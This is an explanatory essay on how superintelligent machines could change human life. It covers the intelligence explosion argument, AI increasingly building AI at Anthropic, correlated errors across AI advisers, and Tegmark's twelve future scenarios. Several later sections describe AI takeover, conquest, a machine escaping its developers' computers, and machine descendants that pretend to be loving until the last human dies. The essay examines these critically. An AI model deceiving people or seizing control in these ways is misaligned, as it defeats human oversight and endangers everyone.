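# How superintelligent machines could change human life for billions of people

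## What is a superintelligent machine, and what would it mean to change human existence?

A superintelligent machine is a computer system, so far hypothetical, that would think better than any person about almost everything. Computer scientists since Alan Turing have predicted that machines will one day far surpass human minds, and philosophers and governments now argue about what would follow. Much of the argument is about whether such a machine would kill everyone. But people might also survive in good health and no longer govern themselves. They might need permission to do things their grandparents did freely, or they might no longer want to do those things.

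The usual definition of superintelligence, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, is any intellect that "greatly exceeds" human performance "in virtually all domains of interest". A chess program that no human can beat does not qualify, because it can only play chess. A machine slightly better than the best people in every profession does not qualify either, because the gap has to be large. The word "virtually" allows for exceptions such as noughts and crosses, which a careful child can already play perfectly. The definition does not require consciousness, feelings or a body, and it does not specify what the machine would try to do.

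A machine might get that far ahead through speed alone. Brain cells fire at most about 200 times a second, while a common processor runs about two billion cycles a second, so a program that reasoned just like a person could do years of thinking in an afternoon on fast enough hardware. Thousands of copies of a program working together could also get that far ahead. Or the machine might think in ways that humans cannot, much as humans use language in ways that chimpanzees cannot.

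### The intelligence explosion

The idea that such a machine might arrive suddenly goes back to Irving John Good, a mathematician who had served as chief statistician in Turing's wartime code-breaking team. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, started from a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The reasoning from there is short:

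1. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
2. So a machine that outdoes every person at all of them also outdoes every person at designing machines.
3. It can therefore design a better machine than people could, and that machine, being a better designer still, can improve on itself in turn.
4. Capability rises with each round, without further help from human designers, and human intelligence falls far behind.

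Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make. organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's* cuts the sentence off there, but the longer extract on the reading site Bookmate includes Good's condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good still thought that human survival depended on building the machine early.

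The third step is the weakest. A better designer may not find the next improvement any faster, because that improvement may be harder to find. Suppose the first redesign takes a year. If each later one takes half as long as the one before, even an endless series of redesigns fits within two years (1 + ½ + ¼ and so on never exceeds 2), and "explosion" is a fair word for it. If each takes twice as long, because the easy gains came first, four redesigns take fifteen years and the fifth takes another sixteen. Both series are compatible with Good's premises, and which is closer to the truth depends on facts about research, chips and electricity that are not in the argument.

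Engineers now call the loop recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines it as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, added that it had not reached that point and that reaching it is not inevitable. Even then, some things would take as long as they do now. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* relays the company's examples: no amount of intelligence can reveal the effects of taking a drug for decades before those decades have passed, bring a constitutional election forward, or turn a stranger into an old friend in a weekend.

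### How far AI had come by December 2026

No existing machine meets Bostrom's definition, but people have begun handing the work of building AI to AI, and the rest of Good's argument depends on this step.

Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026. Montoro (2026), in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*, took the figure from the prospectus Anthropic filed for its stock-market listing. From July to September 2026, the company's average engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic did not say whether a contribution is a single line or a whole set of changes, and a 45-fold increase in code need not mean an equal increase in progress.

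Writing code is only part of research. In September 2026, Anthropic therefore proposed broader measures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, covering how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the AI agents doing it, and where the computing power goes. Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from zero six months earlier, as Huamani reported in *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (2026). Leading a task means completing most of it from a general instruction, with people still supervising. In about 90% of the work, Claude at least did large pieces under close human direction, and about 30,000 AI agents were working on research and engineering.

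METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks investigating whether AI was speeding up AI development at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives a central estimate that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the speedup to help from AI. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so outsiders cannot retrace all of their reasoning. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and is 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. The gain came mainly from AI assisting human researchers, so people were still part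 of Good's loop. According to Globaia's summary, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model.

The most striking result came from mathematics. Primes are whole numbers above one that can be divided evenly only by one and themselves. There are 25 of them up to 100, and they become rarer further along. Mathematicians have a formula that estimates how many primes lie below any given number, and in 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed a very tight limit on how far the true count can stray from that estimate. No one proved his hypothesis for more than 160 years. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof found together with Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes the proof as 17 million lines in Lean, a programming language in which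 a computer can check every logical step. The next day independent mathematicians ran it through several checking programs and confirmed it. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) recounts how Alpöge guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting and how Claude supplied a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

A program can check whether a proof is correct, and much of METR's evidence also came from tasks with clear answers. Bostrom's definition includes domains without clear answers, such as raising a child or settling a strike, and a proof about prime numbers is weak evidence of how well a machine would do in those.

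### Alignment

Where Good wrote "docile", researchers today speak of alignment, the degree to which an AI system does what people want. Some also apply the word to social systems, so that an economy is aligned to the extent that it produces what people need. The difficulty is deciding what "want" means. If someone tells a household robot to make sure that Grandmother never falls again, the robot could comply by strapping her to the bed, which the person does not want. A machine might follow people's orders, the wishes behind those orders, or the wishes they would have if they knew more and thought more clearly. (Bostrom discusses a proposal of the last kind, called coherent extrapolated volition.) These can differ, and different people want different things to begin with. In Bostrom's view, greater intelligence would not necessarily solve the problem, since almost any level of intelligence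 could in principle be combined with almost any goal. An aligned machine would still change human life. People who asked a very capable machine for comfort and safety, and got exactly that, might end up living quite unlike anyone before them.

### Existential catastrophe

Philosophers use "existential catastrophe" to mean human extinction or the permanent loss of most of what humanity could have become. The second kind could happen without anyone dying. For example, a world government might have surveillance so complete that no opposition could ever form. Eight billion people could go on eating, working and seeing their grandchildren, but this would still be an existential catastrophe if no later generation could change the arrangement and it closed off most of what people might otherwise have done.

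A catastrophe would not require wicked rulers. The philosopher William MacAskill has argued that a machine faithful to people's present values could cause one by making those values permanent, if they still contained moral blind spots like the past acceptance of slavery. An eighteenth-century slaveholding society with such a machine might have kept slavery legal forever.

The words "permanent" and "most" make the definition hard to meet. The Black Death killed a large part of Europe's population, but Europe recovered. The death of a language is permanent but takes away only part of what people could be. The definition also depends on a value judgement. Two people could agree on every fact about a world that offers everyone a quiet, well-tended life and still disagree about whether it is a catastrophe. Someone who thinks such a life is the best people can hope for will see no catastrophe,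 while someone who prizes self-government or adventure may see a very great one.

### Four kinds of change

A superintelligent machine could change human existence by killing people, taking collective control away from them, narrowing their personal freedom, or altering what they are or want. The futures scientists have described usually combine these changes, but each has a small-scale version in ordinary life.

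A superintelligent machine would not need to hate people to kill them on a large scale. A faulty boiler has no ill will, but it can kill a family by filling their house with carbon monoxide.

Collective control is people's ability to decide together where their society goes. People can lose it even when nobody forbids them anything. In a town where one mine employs nearly everybody, the residents elect a council, but the council does what the mine's distant owners require because the town could not survive without the mine. Automated decisions can erode control less visibly. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Müller, 2020) gives the examples of programs that decline a credit card or deny bail in ways the person affected cannot follow. Voters, too, can hardly correct decisions they cannot understand, and Müller discusses Henry Kissinger's worry about democracies that come to rely on a system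 that is supposedly better than humans but cannot explain its decisions.

Personal freedom belongs to each person separately. A sixteen-year-old whose parents track her phone and lock it at nine every evening has lost some of it. She wants to see her friends as much as before, but she can't. Müller argued in 2020 that adults were already in a milder form of her position because they could no longer escape the companies collecting their data and still fully carry on with their life and work.

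The last kind of change is to the person, whose options all stay open. A man who used to read on the bus now opens a gambling game, because its designers have worked out which colours and near-misses bring players back. He is doing what he wants, but the company has helped shape what he wants. Müller describes such manipulation, including deliberately created addiction, as the business model of much of the gambling and gaming industries, and says it was spreading to other sellers. Changes to the body also count if they alter what a person can feel or do.

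The four are worth keeping apart because people can suffer one without another. For example, the subjects of a mild and competent king may live much as they like but have no say in how they are governed, while a conscript in a democracy can vote but has very little freedom until discharge. Some of the four are also harder for the person affected to notice. The sixteen-year-old knows what she has lost and will complain about it, but the man on the bus may report that he is content, so a satisfaction survey would miss the change in him.

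### Natural human impulses

Several of these worries concern natural human impulses, meaning the widely shared drives to have children, take risks, compete, explore, seek privacy and form attachments. These drives are part of ordinary life. A couple decide to have a third child although their flat is already too small. Teenagers jump off a harbour wall, especially when other teenagers are watching. A retired man spends his summer trying to grow a heavier marrow than his neighbour's. An eleven-year-old girl keeps a locked diary although she has nothing to hide. Someone moves across the world for a person they met three weeks ago. Not everyone has all of these drives. Plenty of people want no children, and some avoid physical risks.

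A natural urge is also not necessarily good. The fact that people commonly feel an urge does not by itself establish what they ought to do. Revenge and distrust of strangers are as natural as affection, and so is the appetite for sugar, which helped our ancestors when they were hungry but harms people who have plenty of food. The same impulse can also have good or bad results. Willingness to take risks leads firefighters to enter burning buildings and drunk people to drive, and competition has produced both better medicines and arms races.

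Human societies have always restrained some impulses and made room for others, through manners, religion, law and the opinion of neighbours. Laws against duelling, for example, frustrated a very old wish to defend one's honour with a sword, and few people today want duelling to return. A machine that held people back from something they naturally wanted to do would therefore not necessarily harm them. Whether it did would depend on the impulse, the consequences of acting on it, and what life without it would be like.

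## How could one technology change billions of lives at once?

The parents, priests and magistrates who restrained people's impulses in the past could each reach only a limited number of people, and the next village might do things differently. An AI system could reach far more people because it costs little to copy, it works fast, its copies can work together, and a single model can advise a large share of humanity in the same week.

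Dario Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), combined these features in a thought experiment. Suppose 50 million people appeared somewhere in the world in about 2027, all of them far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, and suppose they could take ten mental steps in the time anyone else takes one. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and asked what a national security adviser ought to worry about. The comparison assumes an AI model with these properties:

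- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, from biology to writing.
- It can do anything a person can do through a computer, including ordering materials and directing experiments, and it can work unattended for weeks.
- The chips that trained it can afterwards run millions of copies.
- Each copy works at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, except where it has to wait for the physical world or for slower software.
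- The copies can take on unrelated tasks or work together as colleagues would.

Amodei thought such a model might be only a year or two away, and saw a very strong chance of it within a few years. His forecast assumes that AI's abilities will keep rising steadily as companies add computing power, as they had for a decade, though he granted that they might not. His scenario does not require superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. Even if each copy were only slightly better than the best living scientist, 50 million copies would outnumber all the first-rate scientists in history.

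### Copies, speed and reach

Every new surgeon needs more than a decade of training. An AI model is also slow and expensive to train, but the result is a file of numbers that any suitable computer can run, so each additional copy needs chips and electricity but no further training. OpenAI, the company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, has reported that its models process more than 15 billion tokens a minute for other firms' software. A token is a fragment of text, about three-quarters of an English word. About 45 million people would have to read without a break, at an ordinary speed of 250 words a minute, to keep up.

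Speed multiplies the effect of copying. A million copies working at ten times human speed would do ten million years of thinking in one year. How much of it would be useful depends on the task. A thousand copies could read a thousand case files at once, but they couldn't write all the steps of a proof at once if each step depends on the one before it.

OpenAI counts more than 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users, which would be about one person in seven, and over 100 million of them pay for it, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), which relayed a Bloomberg report of early December. The true number of people may be lower. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026) points to a footnote in a 2025 study by OpenAI and university researchers, who counted signed-in users by login and everyone else by browser cookie. Someone with two accounts, or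 with a phone and a laptop, could be counted twice. But the figure leaves out people who use only rival chatbots, so about a billion is a reasonable round number for people who use AI every week.

Most of these people can get a new adviser almost overnight. In October 2026, OpenAI brought a new model, GPT-6, to every tier of ChatGPT (Moon, *GPT-6 is coming to all tiers of ChatGPT*, 2026). The rollout began on 8 October for the more expensive plans and a day later for the free and low-cost plans, which received a second version of the model (凤凰网, *GPT-6向免费用户开放，ChatGPT新增交互界面*, 2026). By contrast, a medical school that changes its curriculum waits years for the first doctors trained under it.

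### Why shared mistakes do not cancel

Suppose a billion households each ask an adviser how much to save every month, and the right amount differs from one household to the next. The advice is correct on average but typically off by about $10. If every household has its own adviser and the advisers' mistakes are unrelated, one family saves $12 too much while another saves $7 too little, and the errors nearly cancel out across the population. But if the advisers have all learned from the same out-of-date inflation figures, many families will miss in the same direction.

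Call the number of advisers N, the standard deviation of each adviser's error s, and the correlation between any two advisers' errors r, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. To get the variance of the average error (its standard deviation squared), add up N separate variances of s² and N(N − 1) paired terms of rs², then divide by N²:

variance of the average = [Ns² + N(N − 1)rs²] / N² = s²[r + (1 − r)/N]

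As N grows, (1 − r)/N approaches zero, but r does not change. With s = 10, N = one billion and r = 0, a typical household's error is $10, but the average error has a standard deviation of only about $0.0003, and total savings are typically off by roughly $316,000 a month. With r = 0.25, the standard deviation is $5, and total savings are typically off by about $5 billion a month. Adding another billion households would barely reduce the average error. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) treats the formula as a classical result familiar from investment theory, where owning more shares gives no protection against a crash that hits all of them.

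Each household gets equally bad advice in both cases. The cases differ in how they affect everything that depends on many households at once, such as the shops that lose $5 billion in sales in a month.

Human advisers' errors are correlated too, because doctors read the same textbooks and forecasters read the same news. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Spiro gave three AI models from different companies 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known, and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, since a surprising event will catch out every forecaster. The human range also comes from separate research, so the comparison is inexact. Numerical estimates are closer to the savings example. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation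 of Small Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of about 0.91 between the errors in two answers from the same small model, and 0.59 when the answers came from two different models.

Putting these correlations into the savings example gives:

| Correlation of errors | Where that level appears | Typical error in the average | Equivalent number of independent advisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unrelated mistakes | $0.0003 | 1 billion |
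| 0.1 | Human forecasters, low end | $3.20 | 10 |
| 0.25 | The worked example | $5.00 | 4 |
| 0.3 | Human forecasters, high end | $5.50 | 3.3 |
| 0.59 | Different small AI models | $7.70 | 1.7 |
| 0.77 | Three companies' AI models, forecasting | $8.80 | 1.3 |
| 0.91 | One small AI model, asked repeatedly | $9.50 | 1.1 |

On these figures, replacing human advisers with AI would make the average error 1.4 to 3 times as large. That increase is far smaller than the one we would get by comparing AI with perfectly independent advisers. The estimate may still be too high, because the experimenters asked every model the same question. Real households ask about their own circumstances, so their advice would go wrong together only where a common bias affected it. Spiro also looked for signs that AI's mistakes had spread to forecasters on Metaculus after ChatGPT appeared, and found none. But the test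 had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and Metaculus forecasters are more skilled than most people who ask a chatbot for advice.

Extra copies are also poor at catching each other's mistakes. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) had copies of a small model bet against each other on which of two answers was true. Ten copies provided about as much information as 1.4 independent forecasters, and using forty made no real difference. The market of ten was right 67.6% of the time, no better than one copy alone (70.2%).

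One advantage of sharing a single AI adviser is that its maker can correct a mistake for everybody at once, which no one can do for a bad habit spread across a million human doctors. Amodei notes that AI companies fix most of the weaknesses that users find, often within a few months. But somebody has to notice the mistake first, and that is harder when everyone around them has been given the same advice.

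### How the effects reach daily life

A technology can change the lives of people who never use it. Few people have driven a combine harvester, but farm machinery has changed where nearly everyone in rich countries lives and what they do all day. Amodei points out that 90% of Americans lived on farms 250 years ago, compared with a low single-digit percentage now. AI could change production in a similar way, by making goods cheaper, inventing new ones and taking over work that people do today. Amodei has suggested that it might sustain economic growth of 10 to 20% a year. An economy growing at 3% a year doubles in about 23 years, while one growing at 10% takes about seven and one growing at 20% takes just under four.

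In medicine, AI has so far helped few patients, but the help has been important to them. Friar (2026), in *The Work Now Within Reach*, reports that AI-assisted research helped specialists at Boston Children's Hospital diagnose more than 40 previously unsolved rare-disease cases. Friar works for OpenAI, which has an interest in picking its best examples. Still, any hospital with the right records and tests could use the same model, and most hospitals will never have a specialist in every rare disease. Amodei goes much further and imagines a century of medical progress in a few years, with much longer lives and perhaps changes to human biology.

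Information travels fastest because the user needs only a phone. People ask chatbots whether a rash is serious, what a tenancy agreement means and whether to forgive a brother. OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* found that asking questions is the most common use of ChatGPT outside work. Friar counts 2.5 million businesses among OpenAI's customers, and many of them build its models into their own products, so a model can also answer people who don't know they are consulting it. Testing whether the answers change what people believe and want requires experiments on users.

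A government that uses AI can affect even the people who refuse to use it. Amodei gives the example of a state that records every conversation in public places. No police force could employ enough people to listen to all the recordings, but with AI the state could transcribe them and piece together the attitudes and loyalties of most of its citizens. Rulers have always needed many people to carry out their orders, and some of those people could refuse. Amodei fears that a handful of people commanding an army of drones would need almost no one else's cooperation.

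### Would it happen quickly?

Many sceptics accept that AI may become very capable but expect businesses to adopt it slowly. Amodei partly agrees, having spoken to companies where adoption will take years. So Amodei's forecast that AI could displace half of entry-level office jobs allowed one to five years, even though the technology might be ready sooner. But Amodei argues that such delays "merely buy us time", because businesses are taking up AI faster than any earlier technology, and because new companies will either help the slow ones install it or drive them out of business.

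Amodei sells AI to these businesses and gives no figures to support the claim about adoption speed. ChatGPT's growth supports it to some extent. According to Radar Digital, the service had just over 700 million weekly users in July 2025 and 1.2 billion in September 2026. A weekly user may only want something minor, such as a recipe, but use seems to deepen over time. In an OpenAI study that Friar describes, people on individual plans sent about 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than in their first month, and had tried roughly twice as many kinds of task. The argument about new companies is weaker for public services, because a start-up cannot set up a rival to a slow court the way it can take customers from a slow insurer.

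Physical limits are harder to overcome. Suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop: two years of thinking and eight of waiting for cells to grow, patients to respond and regulators to decide. If a machine does the thinking a hundred times faster, the two years shrink to about a week, but the drug still takes about eight years. A machine that thinks better could also shorten the waiting, for instance by picking a compound that works on the first attempt instead of the fifth. Amodei expects AI to speed up the design of robots and then to operate them, so physical work would be automated only a little later than office work. Even so, software and advice could change within months, while houses, railways and hip replacements could take much longer.

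The change could also miss some countries, at least at first. In the second quarter of 2026, OpenAI found that countries with few ChatGPT users per person were gradually catching up with the early adopters. Catching up is easier with chatbots than with robot factories or genetics laboratories. Amodei worries that Silicon Valley could become a separate economy, running at a different speed from everywhere else. Late adopters would still feel some of the effects. For example, a coffee grower who has never used a chatbot sells at prices that depend on traders abroad, who may use chatbots.

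### Do competing models protect people?

The advisers' mistakes might partly cancel if households could choose among many different models. Begin and colleagues reduced the correlation from 0.68 to 0.40 by using two different models, which made ten advisers equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones instead of 1.4. *Wavering Oracles* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026) reports a similar figure, with seven models from several companies equivalent to 2.58 independent ones.

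Competition may not make models much more different, because the companies all want correct answers and train their models in similar ways. Kim, Garg and colleagues examined more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third for random guessing. The more accurate the models were, the more often their wrong answers matched, even when different companies had built them. Part of the cause may be a common training step in which developers show a model pairs of answers and adjust it towards the ones people prefer. In one small model that Begin and colleagues studied, this step raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80.

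A second opinion from another company's model may therefore be less useful than it appears. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a checker from a different model family shared as many errors with the system it was checking as one from the same family did. The average correlation between models' errors can also understate how often all the models fail at once. Chen gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, and all 67 failed on 17 of the problems, about two and a half times the number expected from the correlations.

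Kim and colleagues also simulated how this could affect job applicants. Twenty firms each picked an AI model at random to rank applicants for the same job, then interviewed the top quarter. If the firms had ranked people by lottery, each applicant would have had a 75% chance of rejection at each firm, and about 0.3% would have been rejected by all twenty. With the AI models, about 20% were. Many of them were presumably poor candidates whom a careful human recruiter would also have turned down, but a good candidate whom the models misjudged would have had no other firm to try.

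## What futures have scientists described?

In many of the futures that scientists have imagined for a world with superintelligent machines, people have lost options such as complaining to a court, starting a business or voting for a different government. In a few, there are no people left. In *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2017) described twelve ways the next 10,000 years might go. He chose them to cover the hopes and fears he had met among researchers and in books, and he gave no probabilities. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarizes each one in a sentence or two. The conditions in the last column below come from the longer accounts in *Life 3.0*.

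| Scenario | Who holds power | Do humans survive? | What people may do | What must be true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libertarian utopia | Many competing superintelligences, under property law | Yes, at least at first | Anything that respects other owners' property | The machines stay in balance and go on honouring human ownership |
| Benevolent dictator | One superintelligence, openly | Yes | Choose among many ways of life, but not change the system | Its makers give it a good idea of human flourishing before they hand over control |
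| Egalitarian utopia | People | Yes | Almost anything, on a guaranteed income | Robots make goods nearly free, and nobody builds a superintelligence |
| Gatekeeper | People, except that a superintelligence blocks any rival to itself | Yes, unless they destroy themselves | Anything except build a superintelligence | The machine keeps its one narrow goal while it improves itself |
| Protector god | One hidden superintelligence | Yes | Mostly what they choose, with secret help | The machine values people's sense of control and can stay hidden |
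| Enslaved god | Whoever controls the confined machine | Yes, unless the controllers blunder | Whatever the controllers allow | The confinement holds for generation after generation |
| Conquerors | One or more AIs | No | Nothing | A machine gains the power to kill everyone and a reason to do it |
| Descendants | AIs | No, they die out gradually | Live well and raise robot children | People accept machines as their heirs |
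| Zookeeper | One superintelligence | Some do | Live in captivity | The machine finds a few humans worth the small cost of keeping them |
| 1984 | A surveillance state run by humans | Yes | What the state permits | One state covers the whole world and never loosens its grip |
| Reversion | No one, beyond local farming communities | About 100 million do | Farm, fish and hunt with early medieval tools | Someone erases modern technology and all knowledge of it |
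| Self-destruction | No one | No | Nothing | War, disease or some other disaster comes before superintelligence |

Tegmark's friends and colleagues disagreed about which of these futures they wanted, and people who liked one usually found something in it that bothered them.

### What "plausible" means

A future counts as plausible here if it breaks no known law of physics and the people or machines in it would have reasons to act as described.

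Physics would limit a planet-sized machine's control over faster machines more than its control over people. A message takes about a tenth of a second to cross the Earth and come back. Tegmark estimates that this delay would feel like four months to a small computer that performs an operation every billionth of a second, which is too long for a planet-sized machine to approve the computer's every small decision. But a human thought also takes about a tenth of a second, so the delay would hardly hinder the machine in supervising people.

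Incentives rule out more futures than physics does. Physics would allow every country to give up advanced AI tomorrow, for example, but a country that secretly kept it would gain a great deal. Any plausible version of that future must therefore include something that removes the temptation to cheat.

A plausible future may still be very unlikely. Adding detail to a story makes it more vivid but less likely. If a future depends on five steps, and each has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole sequence has about a 33% chance (0.8⁵). With ten such steps, the chance is about 11%.

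Scenarios can help researchers decide what to look for, even though, as the psychologist Steven Pinker has rightly objected, being able to picture a future is no evidence that it is likely, or even possible. His objection applies to pleasant futures as much as to dreadful ones. The history of nuclear weapons shows the danger of failing to imagine possible outcomes. By Tegmark's account, scientists took four decades to realise that smoke from burning cities could turn summer into winter, and by then governments had deployed 63,000 hydrogen bombs. The warning then contributed to Ronald Reagan's and Mikhail Gorbachev's decision to start cutting their stockpiles.

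This reply justifies thinking about a scenario, but not believing in it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) warns against treating such possibilities as forecasts, and points out that evidence for one step in a chain does not automatically support the rest. For instance, a machine's escape from its developers' computers would not prove that machines could then run a power grid, or that people would fail to switch the power off.

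### Conquerors, descendants and zookeepers

In the conquest scenario, machines kill everyone, possibly for mundane reasons. Tegmark suggests that a machine might see humans as a threat because they keep thousands of hydrogen bombs ready to launch and have nearly set them off by accident several times. Or it might kill people to use the material they are made of. Bostrom's well-known example, from 2003, is a machine whose only goal is to make paper clips, and which could make them from the atoms in human bodies.

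Tegmark compares people facing a superintelligence to elephants. Humans are smaller and weaker than elephants, yet by his count they have wiped out eight of the eleven elephant species and most of the animals in the other three. He concludes that a superintelligence that chose to exterminate humanity would do so quickly. The comparison is weak evidence of total extinction, though, since elephants survive and some humans work to protect them. Sienicki and Sienicki add that people live in scattered places and very different conditions, so anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why adaptation and rescue would fail everywhere. Tegmark's explanation is that a superintelligence would be far more capable than people, but this is a guess, since nobody has built one.

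Tegmark adapts a story from the roboticist Hans Moravec that bears on whether human extinction would be less bad if our successors were impressive. In the story, a machine covers the planets with factories and builds antennas as large as the solar system. Its sole purpose is to rebroadcast the radio message that brought it to Earth, which a long-dead civilisation wrote as a joke, but the last humans die believing that it must be doing something magnificent.

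Moravec was hopeful about machine successors and thought of them as humanity's children. In the descendants scenario, every person receives a charming robot child that learns from them, adopts their values and makes them proud. Humans gradually die out under a worldwide one-child policy. If every couple has one child, each generation is half the size of the last, and eight billion people dwindle to fewer than one in 33 generations, or roughly a thousand years. Tegmark suspects the policy might be unnecessary, because well-entertained people may not bother to have children.

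His main doubt is whether humans could trust their machine descendants. A machine with quite different plans could pretend to be a loving child until the last human had died, when nobody would be left to object. Human parents can't check what their children do after they die either, but they have some reason for confidence because their children are also human and grew up with similar feelings. A robot's good behavior is much weaker evidence of its intentions, because it may have learned to behave that way to please people. So over billions of years, the descendants scenario may differ from conquest only in how the last few generations of humans feel about it.

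In Tegmark's zookeeper scenario, a superintelligent machine keeps some people alive out of curiosity, much as humans keep pandas in zoos and old computers in museums. He notes that people design zoos mainly for visitors, so the captives should not expect the best life the machine could provide. The scenario could also begin with good intentions. If a machine's makers told it to keep at least a billion humans safe and happy, it might put a billion people in a comfortable enclosure with virtual reality and drugs, and use the rest of the planet for something else.

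*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* gives another reason why machines might spare people. Today's language models learn from human writing, and may pick up a faint concern for humanity along the way. Most humans would not let a civilisation of intelligent octopuses die out if saving it were safe and took almost no resources, and machines might feel the same about humans without wanting to share power with them. The Earth catches only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so a civilisation that could use all the rest would give up very little by leaving that share to people. Early on, though, the machines would have only the Earth's land, metals and power stations, and leaving those to people would be a much larger sacrifice. The faint concern would also have to survive every later redesign of the machines.

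### Could people keep their property among much cleverer machines?

In the libertarian utopia, the only law protects private property and applies to every intelligent being. Superintelligent machines own most of the world's computing power and fill large zones with factories. People share other zones with machines and with humans who have partly merged with them. In human-only zones, whose founders agreed early on to sell land there only to humans, life is much like it is today, with less poverty and disease.

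Nobody in this world needs human labour. Land is the only thing people own that the machines want to buy, so it is extremely expensive in the mixed zones, and most landowners have sold a small piece for an income that will support their families forever. People who began without land cannot make this trade, and no law obliges anyone to help them. Tegmark points to *Manna*, a 2003 novel by Marshall Brain, in which AI leaves most Americans unemployable. They are safe and well fed, but they live in cramped housing run by robots, out of sight of the rich, and contraceptives in the water prevent them from having children.

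People do not lose their property just because they have no useful labour to sell. Retired people and babies who inherit houses usually keep what they own. But the people who enforce the law on their behalf have parents, expect to grow old and own things themselves. Only the last of these motives would obviously carry over to a machine. A machine that owns a factory wants its competitors to respect ownership. If it seized somebody's field, its competitors might see a threat to their own factories and punish it.

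Game theorists call an arrangement a Nash equilibrium if no party can do better by changing only its own behaviour. If the machines punish every theft, respecting human property is such an equilibrium, because a lone thief would lose by stealing. But the machines could also settle on an equilibrium in which they respect only one another's property. European settlers in North America, for example, had firm property law among themselves while they took land from the people who already lived there. The theory does not favour the rule that includes humans, so the machines would need some other reason to prefer it.

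The futurist Ray Kurzweil has proposed that AIs will respect humans for creating them. Tegmark doubts it, because humans are capable of gratitude and owe their existence to their genes, but still use birth control. It would be safer to build machines that care about human owners from the start. Their goal would then be to protect people, and property law would only be the means.

Even perfectly honest machines could end up owning the land. They would be superhumanly persuasive and could offer things people badly want. A mother who had sworn never to sell might sell a field to save a sick child. In the human-only zones, residents who wanted such deals could campaign to lift the ban. Each sale would be legal, and each seller might be glad of it, but few people could ever afford to buy land back. If people sold 1% of their remaining land every year, they would have about 37% of their original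 land after a century and less than 1% after five centuries.

Falling birth rates could empty the zones without any sales. Tegmark thinks they could drive humans extinct in a few thousand years. At 1.4 children per woman, each generation is about two-thirds the size of the one before, and a population of eight billion would die out in about 1,700 years. But the rate would have to stay low in every group for all that time. Some communities have large families, and if their children do the same, they will make up a growing share of the population.

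The balance of power among the machines would also have to last. Tegmark asks why they would not merge, or why the cleverest would not take over the rest. If the chance of such a breakdown were one in a thousand each year, the arrangement would have a 90% chance of lasting a century, a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years, and a 0.005% chance of lasting ten thousand. The yearly figure is invented, and the danger might shrink as the machines grew used to one another. If it never shrank, even a small yearly risk would almost certainly end the arrangement eventually.

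People could plausibly keep their property for some generations, and perhaps much longer if the machines wanted them to have it. If only the law protected them, they would probably lose it.

### Futures without superintelligence

*Manna* also contains a happier society, which Tegmark calls the egalitarian utopia. Its people have abolished ownership. Designs are free to use, and robots turn them into houses or clothes on request and recycle whatever people no longer want. Because land is limited and some people would request far more goods than others, everyone receives the same monthly allowance for goods and rent, which is large enough that few people try to earn more. People still invent things out of curiosity or for the admiration of their peers. Brain thinks they would invent more than people do now because they wouldn't have to earn a living.

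People who join the society's network through a brain implant can share experiences, or read a book while the network exercises their bodies. Despite the society's freedom, the network also monitors what they see and hear, and can cut off their control of their muscles if they seem about to commit a crime.

Brain never explains why nobody in this world builds a superintelligence. Tegmark suggests that people lack an incentive, which makes some sense, because people who can have nearly anything for free would have little to gain. But the same people invent things out of curiosity, which could also motivate them to build a superintelligence. The implants might also become superintelligent through ordinary improvements. The egalitarian utopia is attractive, but it looks more like a temporary stage than a permanent one.

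A global surveillance state could stop the development of superintelligence by force. Tegmark thinks only worldwide totalitarian rule could make humanity give up a broad range of powerful technology, because any country that kept it would eventually overpower the rest. He cites the First Opium War, which began in 1839. The Chinese had invented gunpowder, but Europeans had put more effort into guns, and Britain won.

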